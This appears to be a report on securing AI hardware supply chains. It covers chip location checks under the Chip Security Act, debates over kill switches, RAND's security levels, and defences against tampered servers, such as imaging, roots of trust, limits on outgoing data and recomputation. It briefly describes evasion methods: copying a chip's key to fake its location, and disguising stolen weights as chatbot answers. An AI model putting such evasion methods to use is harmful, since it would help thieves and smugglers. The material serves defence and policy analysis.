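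Suppose a company says that its chips are in Singapore, and a chip answers a landmark server there in 5 milliseconds. The chip must be within 500 kilometres of the server. Shenzhen, in southern China, is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so an answer from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay the answer, but that only makes the chip look farther away. A slow answer doesn't prove smuggling, because a busy network can cause the same delay.

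A smuggler could defeat the check by copying the chip's secret key to a small computer in Singapore. Researchers have extracted similar keys from server processors with an interposer, though nobody appears to have publicly done this with an NVIDIA accelerator. A smuggler could also disconnect the chip from the internet. The manufacturer would notice that the chip had stopped responding but wouldn't know where it was.

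Location checks also don't stop a Chinese company from renting chips that really are in Singapore. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* describes a separate bill that would let the Commerce Department regulate such rentals.

### The bill in December 2026

Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, introduced the Chip Security Act in the House of Representatives in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. The Senate then included the act in its version of the annual defence bill.

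Support grew after The New York Times reported in October 2026 on US intelligence officials' suspicions about Megaspeed, a Singapore company that buys NVIDIA chips. The officials had concluded that a former Megaspeed executive with a close relationship to Huang was a Chinese intelligence asset (Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). China's foreign ministry called the spying allegations unfounded. Only press accounts of the officials' conclusions are public, and the allegations concern espionage and smuggling, not altered chips.

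The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad, according to *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, a Bloomberg article by Eastland. The article cites unnamed sources who said that in December Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval congressional leaders needed to put the act in the final defence bill. Congress still had to pass that bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century, so the act was likely to become law.

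### A safeguard or a new weakness?

In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, NVIDIA argues that attackers could exploit a control that a government orders. The company says its chips don't have a kill switch, a function that lets someone disable a device remotely, and shouldn't have one. It compares a chip with such a switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. A flaw in a hardwired switch might be impossible to repair and would affect every chip of that model.

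NVIDIA's historical example is the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US government introduced in 1993 and whose keys the government could obtain. In 1994 the computer scientist Matt Blaze showed that users could forge the data field that gave the government access. The field's checksum had only 16 bits, so finding a forgery took about 65,000 attempts. This is good evidence that a required control can fail, but Blaze's method blocked the government's access rather than giving access to outsiders.

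The wiretapping of Vodafone Greece is a better example of the danger NVIDIA describes. In 2004 and 2005, unknown intruders misused wiretapping functions in the company's equipment to eavesdrop on about 100 people, including the prime minister. The manufacturer had developed those functions for lawful police use.

Supporters of the Chip Security Act reply that a location check is much more limited. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says that checks using a landmark server protect privacy and don't allow government surveillance. It also argues that the United States could approve more exports if it knew where the chips went. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) points out that the act would not let anyone disable a diverted chip. NVIDIA's objections to kill switches therefore don't apply to it directly.

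A location check could still create a security flaw, because the firmware has to accept messages from outside, and a mistake in the code that handles them might let an attacker do more than ask for a location. But AI servers already accept firmware updates and attestation requests, so a small, well-tested check might add little risk. Physical inspections would add no code to the chip, though they cost more and show only where the chips were on the day of the visit.

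The industry also disagreed about whether the checks would work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the requirements untested and potentially unfeasible. Foster says that NVIDIA's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements but never said so in writing. NVIDIA did not confirm his account.

In late 2026 NVIDIA said it would require certain foreign cloud providers that specialise in AI to use Fleet Intelligence, its software for checking which chips they have and where. The tool already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. The customers know about the software, so it isn't a hidden backdoor. But NVIDIA had defended such software as optional and under the user's control, and these customers must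 now accept it to get the chips.

Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require each advanced processor to have an operating licence and verify it before connecting (Infobae). NVIDIA's warning applies much more strongly to this proposal. An attacker who took over the licensing system might be able to stop thousands of accelerators at once, and an ordinary failure could do the same. Foreign buyers would also have to trust the US government not to withdraw their licences during a dispute. For a Chinese buyer, losing a licence this way would be close to the remote shutdown that Beijing accused NVIDIA of building into the H20.

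## How likely is an attack, and what can AI developers do about it?

Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how often hardware tampering happens, so people judge its likelihood mostly by comparing what an attacker would gain with what the attack would cost. Most attackers would do better with software or altered firmware. A state that wants a valuable model and can't reach it over a network has more reason to tamper with hardware. Developers can block many of the cheaper attacks with ordinary settings and checks, but defences against a tampered chip cost more and are less complete.

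### Why an attacker might prefer software

Schneier objected to Bloomberg's 2018 story partly because attackers have easier and less obvious ways to add a backdoor, and the same is true of AI servers. Software attacks are also easier to reuse. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's study of how to protect model weights, describes an example in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*. Investigators attributed the hack to a Russian espionage group, which compromised one supplier's software and through it reached Microsoft, Cisco, several US government departments and NATO.

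A simple formula shows why reuse matters. The cost per target is

*c* = *F*/*n* + *m*

where *F* is the cost of developing the attack, *n* is the number of targets before someone discovers it, and *m* is the extra cost of each use. Suppose a software attack and an implant each cost $2 million to develop. If the software works against 100 targets at $10,000 each, the cost per target is $30,000. If the implant works against 10 targets and each interdiction costs $200,000, the cost per target is $400,000.

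Discovery may also do more harm to an attacker who uses hardware. A laboratory can take an implant apart and may be able to trace its components to a particular factory. Suspicion alone can be expensive for a supplier. Supermicro's shares lost about 40 per cent of their value on the day Bloomberg published its unproven story. A state that tampered with its own companies' exports would therefore put a large trade at risk.

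Finding an implant doesn't always reveal who made it. Investigators have examined implants in Ledger and Trezor wallets, but nobody has publicly identified the attackers. Discovery also sets back software attackers, because the supplier can then fix the flaw they used.

### Why a state might pay for hardware

RAND argues that the full development cost is a poor guide to what a state will do, because states keep teams and tools ready for many operations. The next target therefore costs them closer to *m* than to *F*. RAND cites a 2013 newspaper report that US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011 and planned to place millions of implants. Those implants include malicious software, so the report is evidence of large-scale spying but not of millions of altered circuit boards.

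Model weights are also becoming more valuable to steal. RAND cites estimates that training cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and a thief who has the weights needs little more than computing power to use them. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, expect models to become even more valuable once they can automate AI research. Their draft standard assumes an attacker comparable to 1,000 skilled people who spend years on the operation, with a budget of up to $1 billion. This is a planning assumption, but an attacker with a tenth of that budget could easily afford the implant in the example above.

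Better software security could make hardware attacks more attractive. If a laboratory disconnects its weights from the internet, remote intruders lose most of their ways in, and a spy agency has to consider employees, visitors and deliveries instead. In Techzine's *Blind trust in hardware vendors is always a bad idea*, Brian Dunphy of Eclypsium says attackers are already shifting towards hardware and firmware. The article reports that attacks on devices at the edge of company networks, which Eclypsium sells protection for, rose eightfold in a year. Attackers usually break into these devices remotely through software flaws, so the rise is a reason to worry about firmware but weak evidence about added chips.

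RAND asked experts to rate how feasible 38 ways of stealing model weights would be for attackers of different strengths, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking, but their ratings varied widely for supply-chain attacks, and they disagreed more about states than about criminals. Many of the national security specialists said that most operations by the best-resourced states never become public. If so, the public record understates the danger, but nobody outside those governments can tell by how much.

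On this evidence, a developer is more likely to face software and firmware attacks than hardware attacks. A hardware attack is a realistic concern for the few laboratories and governments that a state would spend years trying to break into.

### Tampering and the five security levels

RAND's 2024 study sorts defences into five security levels, SL1 to SL5, according to which attackers they could probably stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

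| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the hardware measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Modern devices with a root of trust |
| SL2 | Professionals who make opportunistic attacks | Security reviews of suppliers |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Careful choice of hardware; searches for unauthorised devices |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state groups | Audited hardware; hardware limits on outgoing data; confidential computing |
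| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Parts made in-house or by an extremely reliable source; formal verification of key components |

Defending against a state that intercepts servers on their way to a chosen laboratory calls for SL4 or SL5. RAND recommends two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Tampered hardware makes that independence harder to achieve, because an attacker may be able to defeat four security programs together if they all run on one compromised processor.

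The RAND levels cover only the theft of weights, so a system could meet one of them and still give false answers because of a Trojan. Thiergart and colleagues also cover sabotage and loss of service. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort that, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, brings together AI laboratories, chip suppliers, data-centre operators and national security leaders.

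In 2024 RAND said that SL5 was not yet achievable and would probably require government help. The task force wants laboratories to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to activate it within six months of deciding to. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a US national programme with the same goal. Contributors to the task force's draft include security officials from the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI, and Rob Joyce, the former NSA official who said in 2018 that the search for Bloomberg's chips might be "chasing shadows". The draft notes that contributors don't necessarily agree with all of it, but Joyce's involvement suggests that someone can doubt one story about implants and still take the general threat seriously.

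Work on the lower levels continues too. The agenda for a July 2026 NIST workshop (NIST, 2026) lists talks on a RAND standard for SL3, the SL5 draft, and a framework from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

### What AI companies promise

In the May 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to protect certain powerful models against criminals, corporate spies and most insiders. It expected the protections to include care in buying hardware. But it excluded some sophisticated insiders, as well as state-sponsored programmes that specifically target the company, so the promise did not cover a spy agency intercepting a server bound for Anthropic.

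Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, revised in February 2025, uses RAND's security levels. It recommends roughly SL2 for models that could give substantial help with weapons of mass destruction, and SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research. The company cautioned that such measures would do much less good if other developers didn't adopt them.

OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) called for accelerators that can prove their identity, as a goal rather than a commitment, and named supply-chain verification as a possible research topic. None of these three documents commits its company to examining the circuits inside the chips it buys.

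RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the security levels to research methods and design knowledge. RAND says most leading developers might already follow practices close to its lower levels, but outsiders have few ways to check.

### Choosing and auditing suppliers

Buyers can start guarding against tampering before they place an order. Thiergart and colleagues want laboratories to rank suppliers by how much damage their parts could do, and to write security requirements into contracts that also bind subcontractors. They also want laboratories to test a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery. The tests would check that each accelerator keeps the server's processor out of its protected memory, gives valid attestation reports and rejects unsigned firmware.

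These checks make it harder for a careless or dishonest supplier to sell vulnerable equipment. They do little to stop a corrupt employee at a good supplier, or someone who intercepts and tampers with the equipment after it leaves the factory. The buyer also needs alternative suppliers, and for some parts, such as accelerator memory, there are very few. Audits take specialists' time and may delay purchases, so they suit large customers whose orders give them influence.

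Buyers can also make targeting harder by choosing at random which servers will do sensitive work. Suppose an attacker alters 5 servers in an order of 10,000, and the buyer randomly picks 100 of the 10,000 to hold the weights. The chance of picking at least one altered server is about 5 per cent (1 − 0.99⁵). This costs almost nothing, but it doesn't help if the attacker alters every server or if a training run uses all 10,000.

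### Photographing parts before installation

*Private Cloud Compute* (2024) describes an unusually thorough inspection process for the Apple servers that handle AI requests too demanding for the company's phones and computers. Apple inventories each server's components and takes high-resolution images of them before sealing the case and activating a tamper switch. When the server reaches the data centre, several Apple teams check it again and compare data from independent sources, while an outside observer monitors the process. The server gets a certificate only after these checks, and users' devices won't send data to a server without one.

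This should catch many added or replaced parts, and the second check covers tampering on the way from the factory. Apple also limits what an attacker could gain from a few altered servers. Only a small group of servers can read each request, and a relay run by another company hides which user sent it. The attacker therefore can't easily direct a chosen person's requests to an altered machine.

The images can't show a Trojan inside a chip. Apple designs the main chips in these servers, so it has better references than a company that buys finished machines. Apple hasn't published the cost of imaging. If imaging took 10 minutes per server, one station working day and night would need about 69 days for 10,000 servers, and ten stations would need about a week.

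### Roots of trust

Google's Titan chip checks start-up firmware. It sits between the flash chip that stores the firmware and the processor or baseboard management controller (BMC) that reads it. Each Titan creates its own secret key during manufacture, and Google records the matching identity in a database. If someone replaces the board with one from elsewhere, the new board can't be verified as Google's.

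AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA developed Caliptra, an open design for a small block of circuitry that chipmakers can build into processors, accelerators and network cards. When the chip starts, Caliptra checks the firmware from inside the chip, where an implant on the board can't interfere, and records the firmware's hash for attestation.

Anyone can inspect Caliptra's design for mistakes or backdoors, but a buyer still can't tell whether the factory built it exactly as published. A root of trust also doesn't detect added parts that don't change the firmware, and its signature checks may not cover settings that the owner can change.

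The extra circuitry costs little per chip, but chipmakers have to include it years before the chip goes on sale, so Thiergart and colleagues urge AI laboratories to state their requirements while the chip is being designed. Even very large buyers need chipmakers' cooperation. At the event that Andersen and colleagues summarise, speakers from Google and Microsoft said that cloud providers must verify that their hardware is authentic but can't do it alone.

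### Limiting what the BMC and DPU can reach

Once hardware is installed, an operator can prevent many attacks by restricting access to memory. The input-output memory management unit (IOMMU) can limit a data processing unit (DPU) to the parts of memory it needs. The operator can also block the baseboard management controller (BMC) from accessing main memory, where the board allows this, and put all BMCs on a separate network with no route to the internet. These measures would have stopped or seriously hindered the kind of attack that Eclypsium demonstrated on AI models in memory.

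These defenses mainly take administrators' time, though the IOMMU may slow some network-heavy work. Even with them in place, the BMC can still switch off the server, and a malicious DPU can still copy or change any unencrypted data that passes through it.

Thiergart and colleagues propose a stronger arrangement in which the accelerator itself controls access to its memory:

1. The weights or prompts arrive at the accelerator in encrypted form.
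2. The accelerator blocks the rest of the server from the memory it is about to use.
3. It decrypts the data and does the calculation.
4. It encrypts the results.
5. It lets the server read that memory again.

A compromised processor, BMC or DPU would then see only encrypted data. According to Thiergart and colleagues, NVIDIA's Blackwell chips don't fully meet this requirement because their memory isolation depends on the protected part of the server's CPU. That dependence matters because of the interposer attacks on CPU memory. Even a design that met the requirement couldn't stop a Trojan in the accelerator itself.

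### A ceiling on outgoing data

Weights are much larger than most secrets on a server, so a developer can protect them by limiting how fast data can leave. Thiergart and colleagues propose keeping the weights in isolated areas and enforcing the limit in hardware. Staff would carry larger amounts of data on encrypted disks. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had begun limiting outgoing traffic from the systems that hold its weights.

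A limit on outgoing data works even if nobody detects the theft. This is useful because monitoring methods that suit ordinary company networks may not cope with the volume of traffic in an AI data centre, as FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* warns. The limiting device should come from a different supplier than the network cards, since a tampered card could bypass a limit set on the card itself.

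To make the theft of one terabyte of weights take at least a year, a developer would have to limit outgoing data to about 254 kilobits per second (8 × 10¹² bits divided by 31.5 million seconds). If a token takes up 4 bytes of plain text, that allows about 7,900 tokens per second, which may be enough for a research group. A public chatbot that produces a million tokens per second needs 32 megabits per second. At that rate, a thief who could disguise weights as the chatbot's answers could steal the terabyte in less than three days.

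This difference may help explain why RAND's experts disagreed about the measure. Some said it would prevent theft without much disruption, while others thought it would be ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work. Developers can reduce the traffic by removing the model's hidden reasoning before an answer leaves the protected area. But Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that strict limits might rule out training one model across several sites.

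A limit on network traffic doesn't stop an implant from using its own radio, so the SL5 draft also requires shielded racks that reduce radio signals by 100 decibels, a 10-billion-fold cut in power. Even with these measures, small secrets such as encryption keys remain exposed, and RAND points out that some research insights can leak in a brief conversation.

### Repeating work on another maker's chips

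A developer can look for falsified results by running some of the same work on accelerators from another manufacturer and comparing the outputs. But even untampered chips give slightly different outputs, because computers round numbers and different chips add them in different orders.

For example, suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Accelerators keep more digits, but they split sums of thousands of numbers among many small circuits, and each design splits them differently.

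The developer therefore needs a tolerance. One way to measure the difference between two chips' results is

*d* = ‖*a* − *b*‖ / ‖*b*‖

Here *a* and *b* are the lists of scores that the two chips calculate for the possible next tokens, and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squares of a list's entries. Engineers run many ordinary prompts on trusted machines of both types and record *d* for each one. They might set the limit so that untampered chips exceed it once in 100,000 comparisons. At a million comparisons a day, that gives about 10 false alarms a day, which the engineers can investigate on a third machine. A looser limit would give fewer false alarms but let an attacker make larger changes without being detected.

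With language models, if two tokens have almost equal scores, a rounding difference between the two chips can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the two answers may have nothing in common. To avoid this, the second chip can take the first chip's answer as input and calculate its own scores at each position, without generating a new answer.

The main weakness of random checks is that they are likely to miss a Trojan that is rarely triggered. The chance of catching at least one false answer follows the same formula as the chance of finding an altered board in a sample. If the developer repeats 1 per cent of requests, the chance is 95 per cent when the Trojan falsifies 300 answers, about 10 per cent when it falsifies 10, and only 1 per cent when it falsifies one. An attacker who needs a single false payment approval would therefore almost certainly escape detection. For important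 decisions, the developer can avoid this problem by repeating every request.

Repeating 1 per cent of the work on another maker's chips adds about 1 per cent to the computing bill, but adapting a large model to those chips can take a lot of engineering work. The two chips may not be fully independent, since they may come from the same foundry or use the same memory supplier. Comparing their results also won't detect a Trojan that only copies data, because the answers will still be correct.

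### Moving production or checking the parts

IAPS wants governments to move the production of important components out of China. The strongest argument for this is that a government can legally order a company on its territory to cooperate and keep quiet, and no contract with a foreign buyer can fully remove that pressure. Production in an allied country also gives the buyer's auditors and police better access if something goes wrong. This matters most for changes that inspection is unlikely to find, such as a Trojan in an accelerator or a backdoor in an official design.

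But new factories take years to build, and they don't prevent bribery or remote attacks on firmware. What counts as "trusted" also depends on the buyer. After the NSA's interdictions, a government outside the United States might not feel safer with an American server.

Verification works on parts from any country. It can begin with the next delivery, and many checks also find counterfeits and accidental defects. Its main weakness is with chips, because the most revealing tests destroy them.

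AI developers could sensibly use trusted production for the parts that are hardest to check, such as accelerators, BMC chips and roots of trust, and rely on verification for boards, cables and firmware. The United States has a Trusted Foundry programme for sensitive government chips, but Thiergart and colleagues note that private companies can use it only when working for the government.

### What three buyers should do

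A measure is worth buying if it costs less per year than the loss it prevents, which is

*B* = *L*(*p*₀ − *p*₁)

where *L* is the damage from a successful attack, and *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the yearly chances of one without and with the measure. The probabilities below are guesses that only illustrate the method, since nobody knows the real ones.

| Measure | Small company renting GPUs | Frontier laboratory | Defence ministry |
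|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier checks | Choose a provider that documents its hardware | Audit main suppliers; assign servers at random | Use vetted suppliers, including for spare parts |
| Imaging | Not worth it | Every server that holds weights; a sample of the rest | Every server |
| Root of trust and attestation | Ask the provider for reports | Require in contracts | Require, and verify independently |
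| BMC and DPU limits | Ask the provider to confirm them | Yes | Yes |
| Limits on outgoing data | Alerts for unusually large downloads | A hardware ceiling around the weights | No connection to outside networks |
| Recomputation | Not worth it | About 1 per cent, and all high-stakes decisions | Every critical result |

Suppose the small company would lose $1 million if someone stole its customer data and its model, and the yearly chance of a hardware implant aimed at it is 1 in 100,000. Even a perfect defence would be worth only $10 a year. A previous customer who left malicious firmware on a rented server is a more plausible threat. If the yearly chance of that is 1 in 1,000, preventing it is worth $1,000 a year, which justifies spending a few hours questioning the provider. Techzine reports that customers can ask GPU rental companies to attest that a server has the right components and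 firmware. The company should also ask whether the provider reinstalls firmware between customers.

For the frontier laboratory, suppose that *L* is $5 billion and the yearly chance of a successful hardware attack is 1 in 1,000. Measures that halve this chance are worth $2.5 million a year, which could pay for imaging and a small recomputation team but not a new chip factory. IAPS argues that companies underinvest in security because they don't bear all the costs of a breach. If a stolen model also caused $45 billion of damage to other people, the same measures would be worth $25 million a year to society. The difference is an argument for binding standards or public funding, especially for long-term work on safer accelerators.

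The defence ministry can't measure its losses only in money, because a wrong answer from a model that helps to identify incoming missiles could lead to deaths. It should also assume that foreign spy agencies are trying to reach its equipment. But it may have far fewer machines to protect. If it has 200 servers, imaging them all at an hour each takes 200 hours, and it can repeat every critical calculation on a second maker's chips. It can also accept slower work and fewer connections than a commercial laboratory. Its inspectors should examine replacement parts as carefully as new servers, since a technician could otherwise install a tampered network card in a machine that had passed every check.
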